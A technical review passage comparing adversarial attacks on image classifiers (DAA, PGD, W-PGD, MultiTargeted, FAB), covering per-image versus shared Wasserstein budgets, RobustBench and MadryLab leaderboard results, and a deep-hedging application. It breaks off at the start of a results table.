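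When each input has its own perturbation budget, generating adversarial examples independently does not make PGD's result any worse. PGD may well miss the global optimum because gradient ascent can get stuck. Zheng and colleagues are therefore mistaken, in this setting, to give independence as the reason that PGD's examples are "not globally optimal".

Their objection would be stronger for the problem they state, in which a W2 limit of size α applies to the distribution as a whole. W2 measures the root-mean-square distance that the probability mass moves, so small moves elsewhere can offset a large move in one place. DAA's clip instead limits each image separately, although Zheng and colleagues use the symbol α for both limits.

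Take the 10,000 MNIST test digits as the starting distribution and let α = 0.3. The clip allows a change of 0.3 in all 784 pixels of every digit, which is a Euclidean distance of

$$0.3\times\sqrt{784}=8.4$$

per digit, or 28 times the W2 limit. The W2 limit, on the other hand, would allow an attacker to leave 9,999 digits alone and move the last one by

$$0.3\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=30$$

No two images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 are more than 28 apart in Euclidean distance, so an attack could turn that digit into any image. Each limit therefore allows some attacks that the other does not.

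The reported accuracies come from the clipped algorithm, so DAA can't break any image that a perfect per-image attack would miss.

The divergence term in DAA's energy makes each image's perturbation depend on the other images, but it cannot raise the average loss above the average of the per-image maxima within the clip. An attacker who maximised the energy perfectly might even accept a lower average loss in exchange for more divergence. If DAA does break more images than PGD, the extra terms must have led the search to perturbations that PGD could have used but didn't find.

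### A shared budget makes the attacker stronger

Suppose a model misclassifies one input after a change of 0.1 and another only after a change of 0.5. If the change to each input is limited to 0.3, a perfect attacker breaks the first and fails on the second, so robust accuracy is 50%. If only the mean change is limited to 0.3, the attacker can change the first input by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. These changes average 0.3, so the attacker breaks both inputs and accuracy falls to zero.

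Both attackers searched perfectly, so the lower accuracy is no sign that the per-input attack searched badly.

How much a shared budget loosens the rule depends on which average it limits. If d_i is the change to input i, the general form is

$$\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\delta$$

With p = 1 this limits the mean change and with p = 2 the root-mean-square change. As p grows, the largest change counts for more and more, and in the limit the rule becomes a separate budget for every input, as He, Sutter and Gonon (2025), in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging*, point out. For the two inputs above, the smallest δ at which an attacker can break both rises with p:

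| p | What the rule limits | Smallest δ that breaks both inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean change | 0.30 |
| 2 | Root-mean-square change | 0.36 |
| 4 | Fourth root of the mean fourth power | 0.42 |
| ∞ | Largest change | 0.50 |

Under a root-mean-square limit of 0.3, the attacker can't break the harder input even by leaving the easier one unchanged, because breaking the harder input alone requires a root-mean-square perturbation of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35.

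At the same δ, an attacker with a shared budget can always copy one with separate budgets, because if no input moves by more than δ, no such average exceeds δ. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) includes a corollary to this effect for every p ≥ 1. The gap between the two attackers can be very wide. If 100 correctly classified images each need a change of 0.31 to be misclassified, a limit of 0.3 per image leaves accuracy at 100%. A mean limit of 0.3 allows a total change of 30, which is enough to change 96 images by 0.31 each and reduce accuracy to 4%.

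A shared budget also changes the argument about randomness. If the mean limit for the two earlier inputs is 0.25, an attacker with one fixed perturbation per input can break only the first, because breaking both requires a mean change of 0.3. Randomising lets the attacker break the first input every time and the second with probability 0.8. The expected mean change is (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5)/2 = 0.25, and expected accuracy falls from 50% to 10%. Randomising makes little difference on a large test set. To break as many images as possible, an attacker starts with those that need the smallest changes and needs to randomise only on the last one, which can change accuracy on 10,000 images by at most 0.01 percentage points.

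### Replacing the limit with a price

Instead of limiting the average change, one can charge the attacker for it. For a price λ, the attacker then solves

$$\max_{x'_1,\dots,x'_N}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[L(x'_i,y_i)-\lambda\,d(x_i,x'_i)^p\Big]$$

This again splits into one problem per image, by the same argument as for separate budgets. According to Bai and colleagues, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) used a duality argument to train networks with a Wasserstein penalty of this general kind.

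In the two-input example, suppose the attacker gains 1 for each input it breaks and incurs a penalty of λ per unit of change. The penalty is 0.1λ for breaking the first input and 0.5λ for the second. If λ is below 2, the attacker breaks both inputs, and if λ is between 2 and 10, it breaks only the first. At λ = 2, the mixed attack above becomes optimal, because the gain from breaking the second input equals the penalty and the attacker does equally well by randomising on it.

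Under a shared budget, the images are linked only through the budget's Lagrange multiplier. Once that is known, the attacker can perturb each image without considering the others. DAA's extra terms instead depend on the distance between every pair of images in a batch. Raising the expected loss doesn't require these terms, whether the images have separate budgets or share one, though they may still help as a search heuristic.

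### An attack designed for a shared budget

Bai and colleagues noticed that researchers who used distributional limits to motivate a training method still tested the trained networks with ordinary per-image attacks. They therefore built W-PGD, an attack for the shared budget. Their experiments use a root-mean-square limit (p = 2), so the two-input example, which uses a mean limit, gives the attacker more freedom than their tests do.

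The method follows from a first-order estimate. Let g_i be the loss gradient of image i and ‖g_i‖₁ the sum of its absolute values. Moving every pixel of the image by r_i in its best direction raises the loss by about r_i‖g_i‖₁. The attacker has to choose the sizes r_i to make the average rise as large as possible while keeping their root mean square at δ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the best sizes are proportional to the gradient norms, and the average loss then rises by about δΥ, where

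$$\Upsilon=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\|g_j\|_1^2}$$

Repeating this with a small step size α gives the attack:

$$x_i\leftarrow\Pi_\delta\Big(x_i+\alpha\,\frac{\|g_i\|_1}{\Upsilon}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\Big)$$

If two images have gradient norms of 3 and 1, Υ is √5, or about 2.24. The first image moves by 1.34α and the second by 0.45α, whereas PGD would move both by α. For a budget of δ, the estimated rise in average loss is 2.24δ, compared with 2δ if both images moved equally.

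The projection Π_δ works on all the images together. It computes the root mean square of their total changes and, if this exceeds δ, shrinks every change by the same factor. For p = ∞, the step no longer depends on the gradient norms, the projection clips each image separately, and the method is ordinary PGD.

A Wasserstein distance allows any matching between original and perturbed images with the same label. If a perturbed image of one cat resembled another cat in the test set, the best matching might pair those two images. Finding the best matching takes a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues always pair each image with its own perturbed version. This can only overstate the distance, so the attack never exceeds its budget, although it may leave some unused.

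The choice of loss matters more when images share a budget than when each has its own. Cross-entropy keeps rising after the model misclassifies an image, so an attacker who maximises it may use shared budget on images that are already misclassified. With separate budgets, this would waste only steps, because one image's unused budget can't go to another.

Bai and colleagues start from the Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR), a loss from AutoAttack. If the model is right, the loss is

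$$L_{DLR}=-\frac{Z_y-Z_{(2)}}{Z_{(1)}-Z_{(3)}}$$

where Z₍₁₎, Z₍₂₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the three highest scores and the true class has the highest. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 give −0.5, and so do scores of 50, 30 and 10, so an attacker doesn't run into trouble just because a network produces large scores. The loss reaches zero when the runner-up catches up with the true class. Bai and colleagues' "rectified" version, ReDLR, stays at zero from there on. A misclassified image then has no gradient, and the attack stops pushing it.

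### Results on RobustBench networks

Bai and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained for robustness. They used 60 networks for the ℓ∞ norm and 20 for the ℓ2 norm, which measures the Euclidean length of the change to the image. W-PGD ran for 50 steps. They measured the networks' average accuracy under each attack.

| Budget δ | AutoAttack, separate budgets | W-PGD, cross-entropy | W-PGD, DLR | W-PGD, ReDLR |
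|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

With ReDLR, sharing the budget lowered average accuracy by 12.2 points under ℓ∞ and 14.1 under ℓ2. These drops aren't evidence of a flaw in AutoAttack, because it had to keep every image within δ.

The figures for the other two losses are more informative about search. Under ℓ∞, W-PGD with either cross-entropy or DLR left accuracy higher than AutoAttack did, even though the shared budget gave it more freedom and would have let it reuse AutoAttack's perturbations. W-PGD with those losses was therefore clearly far from the best attack available to it.

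ReDLR isn't optimal either, and the published figures are enough to show it. The calculation is not in the paper. RobustBench's Wang2023Better_WRN-70-16 classifies 93.26% of the unaltered images correctly, and AutoAttack leaves 70.69% at 8/255 per image, so it breaks 22.57% of the test set. Now suppose that an attacker applies AutoAttack's perturbations to just those images and leaves all the others unchanged. The root-mean-square change is at most

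$$\frac{8}{255}\times\sqrt{0.2257}\approx\frac{3.8}{255}$$

Running a per-image attack and then choosing which images to change fits within a shared budget of 4/255 and leaves an accuracy of 70.69%. W-PGD, which was designed for a shared budget, is weaker and leaves 73.95% at the same 4/255.

The recipe doesn't beat W-PGD on every network. At 8/255 per image, a shared budget of 4/255 covers a quarter of the test set. On the network listed as Chen2020Adversarial, this would lower accuracy from 86.04% to 61.04%, while W-PGD lowered it to 51.23%. A better version would look for the smallest change that gets each image misclassified, as the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack does, and then use the budget on the images that need the least change. W-PGD may fall short on some networks because it has no step that reduces the change to a misclassified image to the minimum needed. ReDLR stops pushing an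 image once it is misclassified, but any excess change is reduced only when the projection shrinks the changes to all the images together.

For separate budgets smaller than 8/255, Bai and colleagues replaced AutoAttack with 50 steps of PGD to save computing time. They left out one ℓ∞ network, Ding2020MMA, because PGD and AutoAttack gave very different accuracies on it. Leaving it out is a reasonable way to get usable reference values, but it removes a network on which the choice of attack mattered.

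### Estimating robust accuracy from the average loss

The same first-order theory gives a quick estimate of how much accuracy a network will lose. Let A be its ordinary accuracy, C its average loss on images it gets right, W its average loss on images it gets wrong, and V its average loss overall. Then

$$V=A\,C+(1-A)\,W$$

If an attack raises the overall loss to V(δ) but leaves C and W as they were, the new accuracy A_δ must satisfy

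$$\frac{A_\delta}{A}=\frac{W-V(\delta)}{W-V}$$

For example, with A = 0.9, C = 0.2 and W = 3.2, the overall loss is 0.5. An attack that raises it to 0.8 leaves 2.4/2.7, or 89%, of the original accuracy, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. A real attack also raises the loss on images that stay correctly classified and on images that were already misclassified. Because those images account for part of the increase in V, fewer images need to have become misclassified, and the formula gives a lower bound on the remaining accuracy.

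Bai and colleagues avoid running a full attack by replacing V(δ) with V + δΥ or the loss after a single step. Computing both their upper and lower estimates for a batch of 100 images on a WideResNet-70-16 took 1.46 seconds, compared with 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack. For the Carmon2019Unlabeled network, with a separate ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 for each image, the estimated range for robust accuracy was 83.5% to 85.1%, and accuracy under PGD was 84.6%.

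The lower estimate is not a certified bound, although the paper's introduction calls these bounds "certified". The theorem holds as δ goes to zero and ignores terms that are small compared with δ, without stating how large they are at any given δ. It also assumes that the loss can't change arbitrarily fast and that, for small δ, an allowed attack rarely succeeds. At 8/255, the "lower bound" for some networks was higher than their accuracy under AutoAttack, which is impossible for a valid bound. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line approximation, which underestimates the loss at that distance.

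An estimate below the attacked accuracy can still be too high, because the attacked accuracy is only an upper bound and the true value could be lower than both. The lower estimate is also much looser under a shared budget. For the Carmon network at a shared budget of 1/255, it was 11.6 points below the share of accuracy that remained after W-PGD, although that budget is half the one above.

### When the distribution itself may change

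A shared perturbation budget makes more sense for modelling a shift between training data and the data a model meets in use than for modelling an attacker. Someone who submits altered photographs to a classifier has no obvious reason to keep the average alteration small across a whole test set. Sampling alone causes some shift, since a finite sample never matches its source distribution exactly. If the true distribution lies within δ of the sample, the worst expected loss over all distributions within δ is an upper bound on the expected loss on new data.

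In its general form, this guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice for images. Bai and colleagues quote a bound on the expected Wasserstein distance between a sample of N points and the distribution it was drawn from. The bound shrinks like N^(−1/n), where n is the number of coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates and the training set has 50,000 images, so the factor is 50,000^(−1/3072), or about 0.996. The full training set therefore lowers the bound by less than half a percent compared with a single image. Bai and colleagues also point to results that avoid this dependence on n but need further assumptions about the loss and the data.

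Distributional attacks have a more natural use in finance. In deep hedging, a bank that has sold an option trains a neural network to calculate how much of the underlying asset to hold at each date, so that gains on the holding offset losses on the option. The bank usually trains the network on simulated price paths. If the simulator is slightly wrong, all the real paths come from a shifted distribution, even without an adversary.

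He and colleagues attacked such a network with a shared budget. They used the Heston model, in which both the price and its variance move randomly, and measured the loss by conditional value at risk, an average over the worst outcomes. They measured the size of a change to a path by the largest change at any date. Their stronger method, WBPGD, writes each path's perturbation as a size multiplied by a direction and updates them separately. When it attacked only prices, WBPGD raised the loss from 1.93 to 2.45 at δ = 0.1 and to 8.07 at δ = 0.5. A direct adaptation of W-PGD raised it to 7.54 at δ = 0.5.

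The measured loss again depends on how well the attack searches. An attacker who may change both price and variance can always leave the variance alone, so the extra option can't lower the maximum loss. At δ = 0.5, however, WBPGD reached only 7.74 when it perturbed both, compared with 8.07 for prices alone, because the wider search was less successful.

As with images, the paths need to be attacked jointly because they share a budget, not because conditional value at risk differs from a plain average. Raising the loss on any one path can never lower conditional value at risk, so if each path had its own limit, an attacker would do best by maximising the loss on each path independently.

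He and colleagues then trained networks on both clean and attacked paths. With 5,000 training paths, the average loss on a million new paths from the same model was 2.86, compared with 6.21 after ordinary training, and the worst network's loss was 3.60 instead of 10.62. As the training set grew towards 100,000 paths, the difference almost disappeared and both methods ended near 1.95. The advantage followed a similar pattern when they changed the simulator's parameters by up to 10%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from preventing the network from fitting a small sample too closely.

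The tests on real prices cover only five companies from 9 March 2020, with one price path for each. When the simulator had fixed parameters, adversarial training improved the result for all five, for instance from −2.26 to −0.58 for Apple. When the training data included uncertainty about the parameters, adversarial training helped for three companies and made the result slightly worse for Amazon and Berkshire Hathaway. The tests compared adversarial training with training without attacks, so they don't show whether a shared budget works better than a separate limit on each path.

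## Head-to-head tests and public contests on fixed models

DAA limits the perturbation of each image separately, as PGD does, so it can beat PGD only by searching better within that limit. Zheng and colleagues compared the two attacks on networks with fixed weights.

The MNIST and CIFAR-10 target networks came from a public contest. In 2017 Mądry's group at MIT, MadryLab, invited anyone to attack its adversarially trained networks. For each data set, it published one network and withheld the weights of another until later that year. Researchers still call the withheld networks "secret", although anyone can now download them.

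### The tests in the DAA paper

All the attacks in this table had full access to the network and used cross-entropy as the loss.

| Data set | Budget | Steps × runs | PGD | Momentum PGD | DAA-BLOB | DAA-DGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (secret network) | 0.3 | 200 × 50 | 89.49% | 89.29% | 88.79% | 88.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.2 | 100 × 10 | 68.54% | 69.72% | 65.70% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 100 × 1 | 45.09% | 45.86% | 44.98% | 45.07% |
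| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 100 × 1 | 14.59% | 17.73% | 14.43% | 14.52% |

On the 10,000 MNIST test digits, DAA-BLOB caused 70 more misclassifications than PGD did. Momentum PGD, which follows a running total of past gradients and treats each image separately, caused 20 more than PGD. DAA-BLOB therefore beat the best per-image attack in the test by 50 digits.

The lead was largest on Fashion-MNIST, at 284 images. Zheng and colleagues trained that network themselves, so no outside group had already searched for the best attack on it.

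On CIFAR-10, DAA led PGD by 11 images at the usual budget. But with the CW loss PGD was slightly stronger, leaving the network with 46.27% accuracy, compared with 46.30% and 46.31% for the two versions of DAA. Liu and Tsang also ran 100 steps of PGD on MadryLab's CIFAR-10 network and measured 45.31% accuracy at 8/255 and 14.02% at 16/255. If both papers attacked the same weights, their PGD results differ by more than DAA and PGD do in either row, and Liu and Tsang's PGD beat DAA at 16/255.

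The ImageNet test doesn't show whether DAA is stronger than PGD, because it didn't include PGD. The target was an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, and the perturbation budget was 2/255. Fifty steps of DAA, aimed at the class with the lowest predicted probability, reduced its accuracy to 16.43%. Zheng and colleagues compared this with an earlier paper's figure of about 70% for one-step FGSM with a random start. On CIFAR-10, replacing one step of FGSM with 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy from 55.63% to 45.09%, and replacing PGD with DAA lowered it by another 0.11 points. Most of the drop on ImageNet may likewise have come from the extra steps.

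### What the t-tests can show

Zheng and colleagues also compared repeated single runs of the attacks with paired t-tests. Such a test takes the difference in accuracy within each pair of runs and computes

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt n}$$

where d̄ is the mean difference, s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of pairs. For DAA-DGF the p-value was 5 × 10⁻⁴³ on MNIST and 3 × 10⁻²⁷ on Fashion-MNIST. For DAA-BLOB it was so small on both that the paper prints 0.0.

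These results rule out lucky random starts as the reason for DAA's better average in single runs. They are little help in judging the size of the advantage, because a large n makes even a trivial difference significant and the paper doesn't give n. If DAA broke only two more images per run on average, with a standard deviation of 15 images, 10,000 pairs of runs would give a t of 13.3 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁰.

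Every run attacked the same network, so more runs like these also can't show whether DAA would win on another. The tests compared single runs, so they don't show whether the advantage remains with 50 restarts.

Whether the 70-digit lead would hold on new digits is a question about images, not runs. A suitable test is McNemar's, which uses the number of digits that only DAA broke, b, and the number that only PGD broke, c:

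$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The paper gives only the difference, b − c = 70. If b = 70 and c = 0, z is 8.4, and if b = 170 and c = 100, z is 4.3. In either case, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Knowing b would also help an evaluator who has already run PGD, because b is the number of additional failures that DAA would find.

### One run or fifty

Liu and Tsang repeated the single-run comparison on the secret MNIST network, using code based on Zheng and colleagues' code. Over five runs of 200 steps, mean accuracy was 92.79% under PGD and 90.56% under DAA-BLOB. Every DAA-BLOB run reduced accuracy more than any PGD run. The lowest accuracy under PGD was 92.56%, while the highest under DAA-BLOB was at most about 90.9%, given its mean and its lowest run of 90.48%.

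Restarts reduced the gap:

| Network | Runs | PGD | DAA-BLOB | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (secret) | 1, mean of five | 92.79% | 90.56% | 2.23 |
| MNIST (secret) | 50 | 89.49% | 88.79% | 0.70 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 71.5% | 67.6% | 3.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 68.54% | 65.70% | 2.84 |

The first row comes from Liu and Tsang and the others from Zheng and colleagues. On MNIST, fifty runs of PGD broke 330 more digits than an average single run, while fifty runs of DAA broke only 177 more. This cut DAA's lead by more than two-thirds, as one would expect if PGD can break many of the same digits but needs several tries.

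On Fashion-MNIST, ten restarts removed about a quarter of the lead, but ten are too few to tell how much would be left after fifty. Liu and Tsang trained their own Fashion-MNIST network and found a similar single-run gap, 71.21% against 67.98%, so the result doesn't depend on one set of weights.

They also tested their quantised gradients, which let pixels with larger gradients move further. On MNIST, the best version lowered mean single-run accuracy by 0.46 points for PGD and 0.41 for DAA-BLOB. The two attacks benefited about equally, so DAA's advantage doesn't seem to come from making up for the information the sign function discards.

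### The MNIST leaderboard

MadryLab kept a public ranking of white-box attacks on the secret networks, separate from its black-box rankings. A contestant submitted one perturbed version of each test digit. The organisers checked that no pixel had changed by more than 0.3 and counted the correct classifications. They did not limit computation, so a contestant could run many attacks and submit a perturbation that worked for each digit. The ranking reflects effort and tuning as well as the attack method.

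Two of the later entries are improved forms of PGD. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) introduced MultiTargeted in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, and Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) introduced PGD with output-diversified starts in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*.

| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 1 run | 92.52% |
| Nov 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 runs | 89.62% |
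| May 2018 | Logit difference with a chosen target label | 88.85% |
| Aug 2018 | DAA | 88.79% |
| Jan 2019 | Interval Attack | 88.59% |
| Jan 2019 | DAA, several settings merged | 88.56% |
| Feb 2019 | Interval Attack, second entry | 88.42% |
| Aug 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| Oct 2019 | DAA-BLOB with quantised gradients | 88.32% |
| Jan 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| Feb 2020 | PGD with output-diversified starts | 88.13% |
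| Feb 2020 (see below) | Adaptive DAA | 88.06% |
| Oct 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| Aug 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

DAA took first place in August 2018 by making the model misclassify six more digits than the previous leader, an entry by Samarth Gupta. Gupta's entry, a first-order attack that aimed at a chosen wrong label, had beaten PGD with 50 restarts by 77 digits. DAA beat the same PGD attack by 83. Zheng and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, DAA was the only first-order ℓ∞ attack that could outperform PGD. But Gupta's entry had done so three months earlier, and momentum PGD also outperformed PGD in Zheng and colleagues' own MNIST test.

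The ranking also explains why two accuracies are reported for DAA, 88.79% in the preprint's abstract and 88.56% in the abstract that Zheng and colleagues published in the conference proceedings. The first comes from 50 restarts with one group of settings. The second matches the January 2019 entry, which merged the successes of several groups of settings. Only 88.79% is comparable with 89.49%, the model's accuracy after 50 restarts of PGD.

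Liu and Tsang list model accuracy after 50 restarts as 88.56% under DAA and 89.49% under PGD. Both figures exactly match earlier published ones, so Liu and Tsang probably copied them. They did repeat the experiment in five single runs, but the evidence for the gap after 50 restarts still seems to come only from the original paper.

The leaderboard dates adaptive DAA to 29 February 2019, but 2019 had no 29 February, and the year was almost certainly 2020. In 2019, Gowal and colleagues claimed first place with 88.36%, and Liu and Tsang claimed it with 88.32%. Lower scores rank higher, so neither claim would have been possible if adaptive DAA's 88.06% had already been listed. Adaptive DAA therefore came two weeks after PGD with output-diversified starts, and it fooled the model on seven more digits. The leaderboard doesn't list how many steps or restarts adaptive DAA used, so the difference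 may be due to more computation.

Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, made the network misclassify 54 more digits than DAA's first entry did, which may be a sign of gradient masking. This MNIST network may be unusually hard to attack with gradients, which would make it a poor guide to how attacks compare on other networks.

### How PGD improved

Gowal and colleagues usually replaced PGD's fixed-size signed steps with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each pixel's step according to its recent gradients. They started with a step size of 0.1 and divided it by ten halfway through the run and again at the three-quarter mark. They preferred the CW loss, but tuned all these choices for each network.

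With the same 100 steps and 50 restarts as the leaderboard's PGD entry, tuned PGD lowered accuracy on the secret MNIST network to 89.03%, compared with 89.62% for that entry. The better settings thus made the network misclassify 59 more digits. DAA's first entry beat the same baseline by 83 digits, but it used 200 steps per run and so computed twice as many gradients.

Tuned PGD, with 1,000 steps and 1,800 restarts, reduced the network's accuracy to 88.21%. That would have put it ahead of every DAA entry up to that time, but it took 1.8 million gradients per digit, while DAA reached 88.79% with 10,000. The result therefore doesn't show that PGD is the more efficient search. Nobody seems to have run both attacks on this network with equally careful tuning and the same number of gradients.

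MultiTargeted changes the loss. The CW loss always pursues whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, and that class may be one that can't overtake the true class within the budget. MultiTargeted instead gives each wrong class t its own runs, with the loss

$$L_t=Z_t-Z_y$$

Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by up to 0.3 in either direction. After a change of δ, class A's score minus the true class's is −0.2 + 0.5δ, and class B's is −0.2 − δ. Class A's score never exceeds the true class's, since the difference is at most −0.05, but class B's does at δ = −0.3, where the difference is 0.1. From any starting point above zero, class A scores higher than class B, so an attack using the CW loss raises class A's score and ends at δ = 0.3 without success. Half of all random starts fail this way, so at least one of two runs succeeds with probability 0.75. MultiTargeted uses one run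 for each class, so it always succeeds within two runs.

Gowal and colleagues prove that if the network is linear throughout the allowed region, one run per wrong class is enough to find a best perturbation. Real networks are only roughly linear there, and some are much less so than others. On the secret CIFAR-10 network, MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 44.05% and tuned PGD to 44.51% with the same number of gradients. On the secret MNIST network, PGD was the stronger attack, reducing accuracy to 88.21% compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that gradients on this MNIST network change direction much more within the allowed region, and they concluded that using many restarts matters more for attacking it than using a better loss.

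(The MultiTargeted entry on the leaderboard, at 88.36%, also included runs with the CW loss.)

Evaluators still use targeted losses. On RobustBench, AutoAttack leaves one WideResNet-106-16 with 64.64% robust accuracy, and adding MultiTargeted lowers this to 64.58%. Targeted losses take more computation because each extra target needs its own runs. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) propose an untargeted version of AutoAttack's PGD that starts with cross-entropy, and they report that it is almost as effective as the targeted version.

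Tashiro and colleagues changed the starting points. Two random starts can differ in every pixel and still give nearly the same logits, so the attack may take nearly the same path from both. Their method draws a random weight w_k between −1 and 1 for each class and takes a few signed steps to raise

$$\sum_k w_k Z_k$$

PGD then starts from the resulting image. Each restart uses new weights, so different restarts begin by raising the scores of different classes. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with ordinary random starts. Two steps were enough, and Tashiro and colleagues subtracted them from PGD's step count so that both methods used the same amount of computation.

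With 20 restarts, the new starting points lowered accuracy on the secret CIFAR-10 network from 46.06% to 44.45%, but on the secret MNIST network only from 90.31% to 90.21%. The CIFAR-10 baseline, which used the CW loss, was weak. MadryLab's leaderboard lists 45.21% for PGD with cross-entropy loss and half as many restarts. Against that figure, the gain is 0.76 percentage points instead of 1.61.

Output diversification and DAA are both meant to keep the search from repeating itself. DAA's repulsion pushes different test images apart in pixel space, while output diversification spreads out several attempts on the same image according to the network's outputs. Output diversification is closer to what an attacker needs, because a new attempt on an image is useful only if it reaches a point the earlier ones didn't.

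### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

DAA also led MadryLab's CIFAR-10 ranking in August 2018, with 44.71%. Gowal and colleagues report that the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) then overtook it with 44.51%. They themselves reached 44.03% in 2019, and Tashiro and colleagues reported 44.00% in 2020. Other results on the same secret network, all at 8/255, help to show what the attacks cost:

| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradients per image | Accuracy left |
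|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 20 × 1 | 20 | 47.04% |
| PGD | 20 × 10 | 200 | 45.21% |
| DAA | 10 runs | not stated | 44.71% |
| FAB | not stated | not stated | 44.51% |
| Tuned PGD | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| PGD, diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| MultiTargeted with PGD | 1,000 × 200 | 200,000 | 44.03% |
| PGD, diversified starts, tuned | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |

DAA led ten-run PGD by 50 images on the leaderboard, compared with 11 in the paper's single-run test. The leaderboard's PGD entry used 20 steps per run, while Zheng and colleagues used 100 for both attacks in their own comparison. If DAA's leaderboard entry also used 100, the extra steps may explain much of the difference.

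PGD with diversified starts used just 400 gradients per image and broke 26 more images than the distributionally adversarial attack (DAA). DAA lost first place in this ranking to attacks that treat each image separately.

### Why DAA gained more on MNIST

Later results show that PGD had not already found nearly every adversarial example on CIFAR-10, so DAA still had room to improve on it. Tuned PGD with diversified starts fooled the secret network on 71 more images than DAA did.

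Zheng and colleagues instead conjecture that CIFAR-10 images are so complex and sparse that the test images represent the data distribution badly, and that DAA's extra terms then contribute little. They cite as evidence a finding that CIFAR-10 classifiers do worse on newly collected test images. That finding concerns how well classifiers generalise and doesn't show that a batch of 200 MNIST images represents its distribution any better than a batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images does.

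The bandwidth rule also weakens the conjecture, because it gives a typical pair of images the same kernel value on both data sets, even if the typical distance differs. Sparse data could still matter if distances were more evenly spread on one data set than on the other, so that fewer images had close neighbours. The paper reports no direct test of whether larger batches help.

A second explanation, which is untested, is that the kernel terms matter only where the loss gradients are tiny. On MNIST, the repulsion estimated earlier (0.00017) is larger than most components of the loss gradient, which Liu and Tsang put at 0.00001 to 0.0001.

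The same estimate can be made for CIFAR-10. Suppose that two images are typically 19 apart on a scale of 0 to 1, and keep c = 1.1 and batches of 200. The bandwidth is then about 68 and the repulsion about 0.00005. The loss gradients are probably much larger. To lower the probability of the true label from 90% to 33%, an attack has to raise cross-entropy by about 1. If the loss rose in a straight line within the budget, the average gradient component would have to be about

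$$\frac{1}{(8/255)\times 3072}\approx 0.01$$

This is about 200 times the repulsion, so the repulsion would change the direction of very few pixels. But Zheng and colleagues used different settings for different data sets, and a much larger c on CIFAR-10 would narrow the difference.

On MNIST, the straight-line calculation doesn't explain how the attacks succeed. Even if all 784 gradient components were as large as 0.0001, using the full budget of 0.3 would raise the loss by only 0.02, far too little to change a confident answer. The attacks must therefore reach regions where the gradient is much larger, and the starting gradient may be a poor guide to those regions. This fits Gowal and colleagues' finding that the MNIST network is far from linear within the budget. On such a network, moving the input in almost any new direction might help an attack.

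Quantised gradients show a similar pattern. They improved PGD on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not in 100-step runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where accuracy under attack was 45.31% without them and between 45.32% and 45.57% with them. The pattern could come from the shape of the loss on these networks. It can't come from how well a batch represents the data, because quantisation uses no information about other images.

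If the hypothesis is right, gradients should also be small on the Fashion-MNIST networks, where DAA's lead was largest, but Liu and Tsang give gradient sizes only for MNIST. An experimenter could test the hypothesis more directly by recording how often the kernel terms reverse the direction of a pixel's change, then replacing those terms with random noise of the same size. If the attack with noise fooled the networks on as many images as DAA does, the gain would have nothing to do with the data distribution.

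## An independent comparison across many models

Zheng and colleagues tested DAA on only a few networks and had developed the attack on some of them. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein later ran it on nine networks in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, the paper that introduced FAB. They used Zheng and colleagues' code for DAA and their own implementation of PGD with cross-entropy loss. They had an interest in FAB doing well, but no obvious stake in whether DAA or PGD did better.

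### The networks and the attacks

The nine networks comprise three for each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with only a few broad classes. Each data set has a plain network, trained without adversarial examples, one trained against ℓ∞ attacks and one trained against ℓ2 attacks. Croce and Hein attacked each network at five ℓ∞ budgets, using the first 1,000 test images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and the first 500 for Restricted ImageNet.

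FAB works differently from the other two attacks. PGD and DAA look for a misclassification within a given budget, so the evaluator has to run them again for every new budget. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and one run gives the accuracy at all budgets. At each step it treats the network as linear around the current image and estimates the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary with each wrong class l:

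$$\frac{|Z_l-Z_y|}{\|\nabla Z_l-\nabla Z_y\|_1}$$

If the true class leads by 2 and the absolute values in the denominator add up to 40, the boundary is about 0.05 away. FAB moves the image towards the nearest boundary while keeping it close to the original. Once the image is misclassified, FAB moves it a tenth of the way back to the original and repeats the process.

The ℓ∞ results were as follows. DAA had 50 restarts and PGD had 100, except on Restricted ImageNet, where both had ten.

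| | DAA | PGD |
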